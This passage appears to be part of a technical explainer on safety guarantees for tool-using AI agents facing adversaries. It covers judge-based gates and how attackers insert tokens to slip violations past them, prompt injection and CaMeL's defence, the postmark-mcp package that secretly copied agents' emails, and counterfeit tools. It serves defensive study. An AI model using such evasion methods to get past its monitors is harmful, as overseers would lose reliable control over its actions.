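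Ray used half of the 35 violations, 17 or 18, for calibration and kept the rest for testing. A 5% target requires at least 19 for calibration, so the gate would have been just as useless with a perfect judge, and its failure is not evidence of how good the judges were.

At δ = 0.10, a gate using Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the malicious goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. Setting four targets for each of the 23 judges gave 92 gates, and 24 of them blocked everything. Another 26 met their targets even after Ray allowed for sampling error. The other 42 had measured miss rates within their targets, but their true miss rates might have been above target.

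The gate can block far fewer permitted calls when the judge separates the two kinds of action well. On an easier set of 60 tool calls, again with δ = 0.10, the share of permitted calls blocked depended heavily on the judge.

| Judge | Permitted calls blocked |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 58% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 3% |

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

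These tests score fixed lists of actions, but in a real run, an agent may try something else after its call is refused. Suppose a gate blocks a card refund that would pay a customer twice. One agent apologises and stops, while another tries a bank transfer that would also pay the customer twice. If neither agent ever does anything wrong after a refund goes through, their records from runs without a gate look identical, even though the gate has to block the second agent twice to prevent the double payment.

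Ray uses a pair of systems like this to prove that no analysis of unblocked runs and judge scores can always determine the minimum blocking needed for safety. Those data don't show how the agent responds to a refusal, which can be observed only in runs that include one. This also threatens the calibration. If every past violation came from a run without a gate, the violations that an agent proposes after a refusal may not be exchangeable with them, even if no attacker manipulates the scores.

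To see the effect in practice, Ray ran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo tasks under attack, with no gate and with each of two fixed-threshold gates.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

Ray then repeated 389 of the tasks and compared the outcomes task by task. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. With the other judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking redirected the agent. Some of them may be ordinary variation between runs, because 45 attacks on these tasks succeeded without a gate the first time and 38 the second. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on these counts.

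A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the gate first and then applying the binomial bound to new runs with the gate switched on. For the stricter gate, four successful attacks in 949 runs would put the attack success rate below 0.96% with 95% confidence. This treats the runs as independent, which they aren't quite, because the same tasks and attacks recur. But 560 of those runs were office tasks on which no attack succeeded, even without a gate. Excluding them raises the bound to 2.3% (four successes in 389 runs). Which figure applies to a deployed agent depends on the mix of tasks it will receive.

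## Why do guarantees against random faults fail against an adversary?

A worst-case proof covers every run its fault model allows, including the one an adversary would pick after reading the plan. Safety proofs that account for every outcome and strong plans therefore keep their guarantees against an adversary. A plan that tolerates *k* faults also keeps its guarantee if the adversary can cause at most *k*.

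Guarantees against random faults treat some runs as impossible or unlikely because they assume something about how faults arise, and an adversary can deliberately try to cause those runs. For example, a fairness assumption rules out runs in which a tool fails forever, and a statistical bound gives little weight to faults that rarely occur in tests.

### Making every retry fail

When the refund tools fail cleanly, "retry until it succeeds" is a strong cyclic plan. If an attacker takes over the card tool and declines every refund, the customer never gets the money. The plan still counts as strong cyclic, because the model includes success as a possible outcome of every call. The agent also can't discover that the fairness assumption is false, since a fair tool could produce any finite number of errors.

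*OBDD-Based Optimistic and Strong Cyclic Adversarial Planning* (Jensen, Veloso and Bowling, 2001) uses a small game to show how to plan against such an opponent. The agent and its environment simultaneously choose plus or minus, and the agent reaches its goal if the signs differ. If they match, the result depends on whether the agent is in state F or state U.

| Signs chosen | Result in F | Result in U |
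|---|---|---|
| Different | Goal | Goal |
| Both plus | Stay in F | Stay in U |
| Both minus | Stay in F | Dead end |

An ordinary strong cyclic planner accepts U. An agent that always plays plus in U avoids the dead end and reaches the goal as soon as the environment plays minus. But an opponent can work this out and play plus forever. The agent can't safely break the deadlock by playing minus, because the opponent might play minus in the same round.

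In F, both signs are safe, so the agent can pick one at random in each round. It then has a 1 in 2 chance of succeeding each round, whatever the opponent plays, and the chance that it has not succeeded after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

The 2001 algorithm finds *strong cyclic adversarial plans*. It keeps a state only if, for every move the environment could make there, the plan contains an action that might bring the agent closer to the goal. It also removes any action that could lead outside the plan. In the example, it removes U and sends the agent through F. Jensen and colleagues prove that an agent choosing at random among such a plan's actions reaches the goal with probability 1, whatever the environment does. They note that ordinary strong cyclic plans need a "friendly" environment.

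In a larger test version of the game, the agent could move at any time to a second row of states, where it could only play plus and an adversary could block all progress. With *N* states, the ordinary strong cyclic plan has a worst-case chance of success below (2/3)^(*N*/2 − 1), or about 3.5 in a million for 64 states. The adversarial plan took about twice as long to compute, but still under 32 seconds for 65,536 states.

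Randomness helps only if the attacker has to commit before seeing the agent's choice. Suppose an agent can pay through a card service or a bank service, and an attacker can overload only one at a time. If the agent alternates between them, an attacker who knows the plan can always overload the next one. If the agent chooses at random for each attempt, half of its attempts get through on average. But an attacker who has taken over both tools sees each call before answering it and can refuse them all, so no retry plan can guarantee payment.

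### Independent errors and a ledger that always lies

Suppose each ledger reading has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority of three readings is wrong if at least two of them are, which has probability

3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If an adversary controls the ledger, all three readings can be wrong every time. The table also includes a mixed case, where there is a 1% chance that the ledger is compromised and every reading is false. Otherwise, the readings have the same independent errors.

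| Readings | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 1% chance of compromise | Majority wrong, ledger compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% | 100% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 100% |

In the mixed case, extra readings remove the ordinary errors but never bring the total error rate below 1%. A tester who looked only at single readings would struggle to tell 10% from 10.9%, but with eleven readings the risk is about 35 times as high in the mixed case.

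The 1% is also hard to justify. An error rate caused by network congestion may stay roughly stable, but the chance of a compromise depends on what attackers decide to do. Someone who can use false readings to collect refunds twice has a reason to raise that chance.

Converting a fault budget into a probability has the same problem, because it also assumes independent faults. An attacker who controls a tool that the plan calls three times can cause three faults in every run.

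### Counting tools instead of faults

The fault-tolerant refund plan handled false ledger readings by majority vote, which takes up to 2*k* − 1 readings after an error. Raising the budget from *k* = 2 to *k* = 10 therefore raises the number of readings from three to 19. The extra readings don't help against an attacker who has compromised the ledger, because all 19 can be false and the budget allows for only nine false ones. A budget of *k* faults is therefore not equivalent to a budget of *k* compromised tools, since a single compromised tool can cause more than *k* faults.

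Research on distributed systems often limits the number of unreliable participants but not the number of false messages each one sends. A *Byzantine* participant may send anything, including different messages to different recipients. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies this idea to groups of language-model agents. Its definition covers both hostile agents and agents that follow the rules but make mistakes, because reliable agents can't tell the two apart. For a tool-using agent, the corresponding limit would be on the number of tools that may return anything at all.

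*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard Byzantine model assumes a fixed, known number of bad participants. In a deployed system, that number may be hard to know because it can change as an attack spreads between agents or arrives through the software supply chain. If the card refund, bank transfer and ledger tools all use the same infected library, a designer who allowed for one compromised tool may face three.

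An adversary who can exceed the fault budget can also place the faults where they do the most damage. In Domshlak's example for *k* = 1, the agent tries a safe step and, if that fails, takes a shortcut that can lead to a dead end. If each step failed independently 5% of the time, the agent would reach the dead end in one run in 400, but an adversary who can cause two faults can send it there in every run.

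### A proof that no plan is enough

Suppose the refund agent has two payment tools and a ledger, and learns about payments only from their replies. An adversary can replace a payment tool's reply with an error and choose what the ledger returns. The payment tools treat each call as a new request, so they don't recognise a repeated refund. Then no plan that uses only these tools can guarantee exactly one refund.

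A plan that never tries to pay leaves the customer without a refund. Any other plan could face either of two worlds, which differ from the agent's first payment call onward. In World A, the payment goes through, but the adversary replaces the confirmation with an error and makes the ledger omit that payment from then on. In World B, an ordinary fault stops the payment, and every reply is accurate. All later payments work normally in both worlds.

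| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| First payment call | Money moves | No money moves |
| Reply to that call | Error | Error |
| Ledger after *j* later payments | *j* refunds | *j* refunds |
| Refunds the customer has received | *j* + 1 | *j* |

The agent sees the same error in both worlds, so it makes the same next call. A ledger lookup returns the same answer in both, and a payment has the same effect and returns the same reply. The agent therefore still has the same information in both worlds, and it keeps making the same calls until the run ends. If it makes *j* more payments, the customer ends up with *j* + 1 refunds in World A and *j* in World B. These can't both equal one, so the plan fails in at least one world.

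Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. For any sequence of coin tosses, the agent again makes the same calls in both worlds and succeeds in at most one of them. Its chances of success in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in one of them it succeeds no more than half the time.

More ledger readings don't help because a reading is evidence only if it is more likely in one world than in the other. If a ledger is wrong at random 10% of the time, the reading "no refunds" is nine times as likely when the customer hasn't been paid as when they have. Three such readings multiply the odds that the customer hasn't been paid by 729. In both World A and World B, the ledger always returns "no refunds" until the agent pays again, so a hundred readings leave the odds unchanged.

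Sending another refund is correct whenever the agent is in World B. An agent could reasonably send one on the assumption that compromised ledgers are rare, but this doesn't guarantee a correct result, because the adversary can create World A in every run.

Worst-case planning handles this correctly if the fault model includes the adversary's false reports. A planner that works with belief states will then find that no lookup can distinguish *n* = 0 from *n* = 1 and will report that no strong plan exists. Paying once and then stopping is still safe, as long as the payment tool never executes a call twice.

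The proof applies to any agent, however capable. Current agents can be misled even without such a carefully matched pair of worlds. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), three agent designs using a GPT model completed 92–99% of 118 data tasks when the tools worked correctly, but only 59–67% when the tools silently returned corrupted results. In some runs, the agents adopted the false conclusions without checking them. The lower completion rates are averages over the corruptions tested, so a determined attacker might do more damage.

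### Attacking a calibrated gate

The guarantee from conformal calibration requires the risk scores of new violations to be exchangeable with those of past ones. An attacker can break this assumption by changing what the judge reads, so that new violations get lower scores than similar ones did before.

Ray derives a bound for an attacker who knows the judge's scoring method and threshold. The attacker can make limited changes to the text the judge sees, such as inserting up to a fixed number of tokens into a tool's output. These changes don't affect the agent's proposed action, its effect or whether it violates the policy.

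Let η be the largest increase that this attacker can cause in the chance of missing a violation at any one step. For a run of *H* steps and an acceptable risk of δ, calibration holds the chance of a miss to δ/*H* per step. Under attack, it can rise to δ/*H* + η. Adding the chances for all *H* steps gives

P(unsafe run) ≤ *H* · (δ/*H* + η) = δ + *H* · η.

With δ = 0.05, *H* = 10 and η = 0.02, the bound rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The calibration allowed a miss rate of only 0.5% per step, so an attack that adds two percentage points multiplies it by five. If η reached 0.095, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing.

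The actual risk can come close to this bound. If the agent proposes a violation at every step and the gate misses each one independently with probability 2.5%, at least one gets through in 22.4% of ten-step runs. In Ray's experiments, most of the judges missed more violations under attack.

If η is less than δ/*H*, calibrating to the stricter target of δ/*H* − η restores the original guarantee. In this example, η is too large by a factor of four. The designer would also need a proven upper limit on η, which attack experiments can't provide because a better attack may exist.

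Ray's bound doesn't cover an attacker who changes which violations the agent attempts. Suppose a gate misses 0.5% of past violations and always gives the same action the same score. An attacker who finds one of the missed actions can keep steering the agent towards it, and the gate will miss it every time. The calibration would be correct for the past violations but of little use for predicting how often the gate misses the ones this attacker chooses.

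The binomial bound from ordinary testing has a similar weakness, because a hostile tool can behave well during testing and change afterwards.

### Doing what was asked, and something more

In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp turned malicious. It let AI agents send email through the Postmark service using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package. An impostor had published it under the company's name, built up trust over 15 versions, and then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly sent a blind copy of each email to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

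The Hacker News (2025) reported that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later. The package had 1,643 downloads before the developer deleted it. Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, guessed that about 300 organisations were affected. Koi assumed that a fifth of weekly downloads were in active use, and it sells protection against such packages, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

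The attack took a single added line. It belongs in the row for additional effects in the first section's table of faults. The intended recipient received the email, and the tool correctly reported sending it. Koi notes that the agent saw only a working email tool.

A postcondition check wouldn't have caught this. The contract might require that the recipient gets the email and that the reply contains a message ID, and both would be true. A stronger contract could also require that nothing else happens, but the reply can't show whether that is true. A verified plan has the same weakness, because the proof assumes that each call changes only what the model allows it to change.

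A gate that checks the agent's calls would also miss the second address, because the tool adds it only after the gate has allowed the call. Under Ray's example policy against sending personal data to unapproved recipients, the gate would check only the address in the agent's call, which is on the approved list.

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SINGED*, call such a tool a *functional counterfeit*. On the test inputs, it produces the same output as an honest version but also does something the task forbids, such as transmitting data or reading an unrelated file. They prove that if honest and counterfeit runs are equally likely, a judge given only the request, input and output can do no better than chance at telling them apart. The argument resembles the one about the ledger. Since the judge receives the same information in both cases, its verdicts can't depend on which version ran.

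Another experiment tested whether agents avoid counterfeits when they can inspect the code first. Each agent chose between three similarly named sources, one counterfeit and two harmless. In a study that randomized their order, agents ran the counterfeit in 27 of 60 trials when it was listed first, and never when it was second or third. Every output passed the task's own check, so an evaluation based on outputs would have counted all these runs as successes.

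Requiring agents to compare the sources before choosing prevented the failures when the harmful code was easy to find. When the code was buried deeper, comparison reduced the failure rate from 15.7% to 4.2%. But seven models that had never run the counterfeit when harmless alternatives were available ran it in 55 of 175 tests when it was the only source. They may have avoided it earlier more because they had an alternative than because they recognised the danger.

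Testing a tool's responses more thoroughly doesn't solve this problem either. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records how a trusted tool responds to a bank of test inputs. Later, it secretly selects some of those inputs and compares the tool's new responses with the recorded ones. The selection is secret because a hostile tool that knew which inputs had been selected could answer only those correctly.

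For eight tools, the replacement behaved differently on at least some of the recorded inputs, and 32 random inputs were enough to reject a replacement 99.4% of the time. For two others, the replacement gave the expected response to every recorded input, so the system accepted it no matter how many inputs it used. A tool that gives all the right answers while copying the data elsewhere would also pass.

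Chen, Zhang and colleagues also checked 59 real MCP tools repeatedly over eleven weeks. Seven changed their responses even though the researchers had kept the software versions the same. These changes weren't necessarily malicious, but they show that a tool can stop matching its test results without a new version number. The number of changes may be higher, because this method finds only those that affect a response.

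## Which guarantees hold against an adversary, and what do they cost?

A strong plan is a winning strategy in a game between the agent and its environment. In state *s*, the agent picks an action *a*, the environment picks any outcome in γ(*s*, *a*), and the agent wins if it reaches the goal. A strong plan wins against every sequence of outcomes, so it still works when an attacker chooses them. A strong cyclic plan is guaranteed to win only if the environment is fair, and a weak plan wins only if the environment picks outcomes that lead to the goal.

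The drawback is that the agent often has no winning strategy. For example, when refund errors are clean, the opponent wins by declining every refund. Listing more outcomes in the model makes a guarantee cover more attacks, but it also gives the opponent more moves.

To restore a guarantee, the designer has to give the agent better tools or better evidence, restrict what the adversary can influence, or require only that the agent avoid disaster.

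### Making a repeated refund harmless

An *idempotency key* is a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The payment processor stores the key with the payment and doesn't pay again if a second request arrives with the same key. The table shows how many refunds the customer receives if the agent repeats a card refund after an error and the second call gets through.

| Plan | No error | Error; refund never ran | Error; refund ran, reply lost | Error; refund still in flight |
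|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat without a key | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Repeat with the same key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column requires the processor to compare each new request with those in progress as well as those it has finished.

The key also defeats the adversary from the previous section, who hid a payment behind an error message and left it out of the ledger. The agent still can't tell whether the first payment went through, but repeating the request is right in both cases. If at most *k* requests can fail to take effect, the agent can send the same request *k* + 1 times and ignore every reply. At least one request succeeds, and the processor pays once. This plan is both strong and linear. None of its steps depends on a report, so false reports can't mislead the agent.

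An attacker who can block every request can prevent the customer's refund, but the customer will never receive two. The safety half of "exactly once" (at most one refund) therefore holds however many faults occur.

All of this works only if the processor enforces the key, and a compromised processor could ignore it and pay twice. The software that carries the request must also pass the key on unchanged, because a malicious package like postmark-mcp could send a second request with a different key.

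Every attempt at the same refund has to use the same key, so an agent that makes up a new key for each retry gets no protection. It is safer for the software around the language model to create the key and save it before the first call, so that a restart doesn't produce a different one. The processor has to keep the key for as long as the agent might retry. It also has to try the refund again if the first attempt failed, because if it returns the stored error for every later request with that key, the customer never gets the money. A key works only within one processor. If the agent gives up on the card and makes a bank transfer through another company, that company has no record of the key, and the customer may end up with $80.

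An idempotency key prevents duplicates but doesn't show that the call did what it should. For agents that use engineering software, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, list idempotency keys among the controls on a call and require a separate check of what the call changed. In their example, an agent redesigns a cooling plate for a battery. The design program saves the new file successfully, but the width of the cooling channels, which had to change, is still 1.5 mm.

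### Asking several sources

If the processor doesn't support keys, the agent needs evidence about the first payment that the attacker can't falsify. If it can consult 2*f* + 1 sources, of which at most *f* are compromised, then at least *f* + 1 give the correct answer, and the majority is right. With only 2*f* sources, the compromised ones could produce a tie. Unlike the fault budget for ledger readings, this limit doesn't depend on how often each source gives a false answer.

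An agent can use fewer sources, only *f* + 1, if it stops and asks for help whenever they disagree. At least one of them is honest, so if they all agree, their answer is right. This is enough for safety, but a single compromised source can block the refund by contradicting the others.

A better-known result requires 3*f* + 1 participants. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved it in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) for a different task, in which participants must agree among themselves by exchanging messages.

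| Number needed | For *f* = 1 | Guarantee if at most *f* are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| *f* + 1 sources | 2 | A unanimous answer is right |
| 2*f* + 1 sources | 3 | The majority answer is right |
| 3*f* + 1 replicas | 4 | The honest replicas can agree with one another |

To see why agreement is harder, suppose one of a ledger's three replicas is compromised. Replica 1 sends an update to the others. Replica 2 receives "paid", but replica 3 reports receiving "not paid". Either replica 1 sent two different messages or replica 3 misreported what it received, and replica 2 can't tell which. An agent that reads three sources itself doesn't have this problem, because nobody else has to reach the same conclusion. The bound of 3*f* + 1 also assumes that participants can misreport what others told them. If every message carries an unforgeable signature, replica 3 can't alter replica 1's message,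 and fewer replicas are enough.

The main difficulty with voting is finding sources that an attacker can't control together. For *f* = 1, the refund agent might use the processor's record, the receiving bank's record and its own company's ledger. But if the ledger just copies the processor's data, a false entry appears in both, and the two count as one source. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in engineering. If two agents report simulations that use the same faulty mesh (the grid of small cells on which the program calculates), the second report adds no independent evidence.

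Suppose three sources each have a 1% chance of being compromised, independently of one another. The chance that at least two are compromised is

3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single source. If there is also a 0.1% chance that an infected library compromises all three at once, the total rises to about 0.13%. Adding more sources that use the same library can't bring it below 0.1%.

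While the first refund is pending, honest sources may all correctly return "not refunded", just as a single ledger may. The vote therefore protects the agent only once that refund has either gone through or permanently failed.

### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

An attacker doesn't need to falsify a ledger if it can tell the agent what to do. In a *prompt injection* attack, something the agent reads, such as a customer's email, contains instructions that the agent then follows. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 under the title *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps such text from choosing the agent's actions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works:

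1. A *privileged* language model writes a plan from the user's trusted request.
2. A *quarantined* language model processes the untrusted data. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the call against security policies, which can restrict where a value from a given source may go.

For example, an employee might ask the agent to refund the order mentioned in a customer's email. The plan is to extract the order number, look up the order and send the money to the account on file. Suppose the email also contains an instruction to pay a stranger's account. The quarantined model may follow this instruction and return the stranger's account number, but it can't make a payment. If the number reaches the refund call, a policy that accepts account numbers only from the customer's file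 will block the payment.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add calls to the plan or send a value where the policies forbid it, even if the quarantined model is completely fooled. This guarantee depends on the interpreter, the policies and the user's request being trustworthy. The main experimental evidence comes from *AgentDojo*, the benchmark of hidden malicious instructions on which Ray tested gates. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks while task performance remained comparable.

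That benchmark may not measure every drawback. An agent that plans before it reads the untrusted data can't easily carry out a request like "follow the steps in this email", because the email isn't allowed to determine the plan. Someone also has to write the policies, and a strict one will block some honest requests. A customer who really has changed banks would need another way to update the account on file.

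CaMeL also can't detect false values, because its interpreter records where a value came from but not whether it is correct. Suppose the plan is to issue a refund if the ledger shows no earlier one, and a compromised ledger returns an empty record for a customer who has already been refunded. The plan permits the refund and every value goes where the policies allow, so the customer gets paid twice. The attacker couldn't add a call to the plan, but it could control which branch the agent took. A policy could forbid any payment that depends on the ledger, but then the agent couldn't use the ledger to decide whether to pay.

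Like any gate that checks a call before the tool runs, the interpreter would also have missed the second address that postmark-mcp added.

### Staying where outside events can't force a dead end

The world can also change without any call from the agent. In the first section's example, a colleague opened a dashboard and refunded the same customer by hand. *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) models such changes as *events*. An event has a precondition and effects, like an action, but the agent doesn't control it. The agent and the environment take turns, and on its turn the environment may trigger several events at once, as long as they don't interfere with each other.

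They call a state *safe* if no sequence of events can turn it into a dead end while the agent does nothing. This is stricter than the earlier definition, which allowed the agent to act to avoid a failure.

Suppose the colleague can issue one manual refund while the customer's order is open. Before anyone pays a refund, the state is safe, because the colleague's refund would only bring *n* to 1. If the agent pays first and leaves the order open, the state is unsafe, because the colleague could bring *n* to 2. The agent should therefore lock the order, read the ledger and pay only if the customer hasn't been refunded.

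When an agent can't stay in safe states, it can cross unsafe ones in short stretches that no event can disrupt. Chrpa and colleagues call such a stretch a *robust plan*, a fixed sequence of actions that succeeds whatever events occur. "Robust" here means guaranteed, unlike "robust in tests" in the first section. Their planner finds a robust plan by tracking which facts events might have changed. It allows an action only if its precondition certainly holds, but treats an event as possible if its precondition might hold.

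Robust plans for a whole task rarely exist, because uncertainty about the world grows with every step. The agent therefore moves from one safe state to another:

1. Look for a robust plan that leads all the way to the goal. If there is one, carry it out.
2. Otherwise, make an ordinary plan with as few unsafe actions in a row as possible.
3. Carry out the longest opening part of the plan that is certain to succeed and end in a safe state.
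4. If there is no such part, look for a robust route to the plan's next safe state. If there is none, wait.
5. Observe the new state and return to step 3.

In one test problem, an underwater vehicle has to collect samples and cross a ship's route. At the first crossing, the vehicle needs five steps to get across and the ship needs eight to get in the way, so the vehicle goes ahead. At the next crossing, the ship could arrive in time to hit the vehicle, so the vehicle stops in a safe state, observes where the ship is, and passes behind it.

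Chrpa and colleagues compared this method with two that replan when something goes wrong and one that steers away from states close to a dead end. They ran each method 100 times on each of six underwater problems and six problems based on a computer game in which platforms shrink and disappear.

| Method | Successful underwater runs, out of 600 | Successful platform runs, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
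| Replan when the next action is impossible | 441 | 79 |
| Replan after every event | 413 | 47 |
| Steer away from states near a dead end | 573 | 563 |
| Move between safe states | 600 | 600 |

A planner that looked for complete strong cyclic plans solved only one of the 12 problems within half an hour, although all of them have solutions.

Events in these runs were random, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the method would perform against an adversary. The safety argument is stronger because it covers every choice of events in the model. If the agent starts in a safe state, each round of the procedure leaves it in one. The argument doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches its goal, since an opponent could make the vehicle wait forever by keeping a ship near the crossing. The method can also get stuck where a strong cyclic plan would succeed. For example, no fixed sequence of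 moves is certain to cross three shrinking platforms in a row, but an agent that watches the platforms and steps back when necessary can do it. Experts also have to specify which states are safe, and a mistake there undermines the guarantee.

*On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2024) gives the environment more power by allowing any finite sequence of events to occur between two actions. To check a fixed plan, an ordinary planner searches for events between the agent's actions that would make a later action impossible or prevent the plan from reaching its goal. If the planner proves that no such events exist, the plan is robust. Deciding whether a plan is robust is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning.

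That paper's method could miss some robust plans because it overestimated what events can do. For example, it did not account for fuel consumption, so it treated a ship with an almost empty tank as able to travel its whole route. *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2026) corrects this by working out exactly which variables events could have changed at each point. A fixed plan is robust if and only if neither its actions nor the goal at the end depend on a variable that events could have changed by that point.

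The experiments used 12 problems involving ships with limited fuel or dogs on leashes. The old method classified all 12 as unsolvable, though nine had a robust plan. Both new methods classified every problem correctly, and the more elaborate one took less than 200 seconds on each.

A robust plan, like sending *k* + 1 refund requests with one key, doesn't require the agent to observe anything along the way, so an adversary can't defeat the plan with false reports. But such a plan can't handle any task in which the agent has to look something up before choosing the next call.

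### A certified controller with a fixed list of actions

*Stable Agentic Control* (2026) applies a different kind of proof to an agent that defends a company's network by configuring endpoint detection and response software, which monitors individual computers for signs of attack. A language model chooses the strategy, but only from a finite catalogue of actions. Deterministic tools do the calculations, such as finding the best defence against an attacker who will respond to it.

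The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, which gives each state of the system a number that measures how far it is from where it should be. Without disturbances, the number falls until the system settles. With an attacker present, the proof establishes *input-to-state stability*. In its standard form, with *d*ₜ for the distance from the desired state at time *t* and *u* for the size of the largest disturbance so far, this means

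*d*ₜ ≤ β(*d*₀, *t*) + σ(*u*).

The first term shrinks to zero over time. The second is zero without a disturbance and grows with *u*. An attack of limited size can therefore push the system only a limited distance off target, though it may still do some damage. In *Autonomous AI Cyber Defense You Can Trust in Production*, Horizon3, the security company behind the research, describes this result as defences that improve in normal operation and stay "bounded under adversarial pressure".

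The theorem prover Lean 4 checked the proof, which contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. This makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but Lean can't check whether the definitions describe a real network correctly.

Two further results extend the certificate to any controller and any adversary whose actions come from the catalogues. This is a strength for the controller, because the company can replace one language model with another and keep the certificate as long as the new model's actions are on the list. For the adversary, the catalogue is a fault model, so the certificate doesn't cover an intruder who uses a newly discovered vulnerability or any other technique missing from it. In *Horizon3 Announces Breakthrough Research Making Autonomous AI Cyber Defense Safe to Deploy* (2026), the company claims that its system remains stable "even when attackers try new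 tactics", but the certificate supports this only for tactics in the catalogue.

The researchers also tested their claims on 282 attack graphs from real companies, which map the steps an intruder could take through a network, and the claims held with some margin. In a separate test, a controller using Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the attacker's expected payoff by 59% compared with a simple rule that takes the best immediate option, with identical results in all 40 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 found worse defences but never left the catalogue, which mainly shows that the software's enforcement of the catalogue works. The 59% is a reduction in the game's calculated payoff, so actual break-ins might fall by a different amount. Horizon3 sells a product based on this work, which is another reason to want independent tests.

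A refund agent could have a similar catalogue, with a ledger lookup, a refund to the account on file and a handover to a person. This would stop it from paying strangers. But unless every refund also carried an idempotency key, the agent could still issue the same refund twice, because two permitted calls can together produce a forbidden result.

### Comparing the five approaches

| Approach | What has to be trustworthy | What holds against an adversary | Main cost |
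|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotency key | The processor, and the software that stores and sends the key | The customer never gets the same refund twice | Works only where the processor supports keys, and not across processors |
| Separately controlled sources | At least *f* + 1 of the 2*f* + 1 sources | The majority is right about a payment that has settled | Enough independent sources may not exist |
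| CaMeL | The interpreter, the policies and the user's request | Untrusted text can't add calls or send values where policies forbid | Someone must write the policies, and some tasks don't fit |
| Moving between safe states | The model of events, the list of safe states and the agent's observations | No modelled event can force a dead end | The agent may wait forever |
| Controller with a fixed catalogue | The tools, the network model and both catalogues | Listed attacks have a bounded effect | No flexibility beyond the list, and no cover for unlisted attacks |

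A designer can combine these approaches because they block different attacks. An idempotency key stops the agent from issuing the same refund twice, but a malicious email might lead it to start a second refund with a new key. CaMeL would prevent the email from adding that call. The combined guarantee requires both the payment processor and CaMeL's interpreter to be trustworthy, so each added layer covers more attacks but also adds a component that must not fail.
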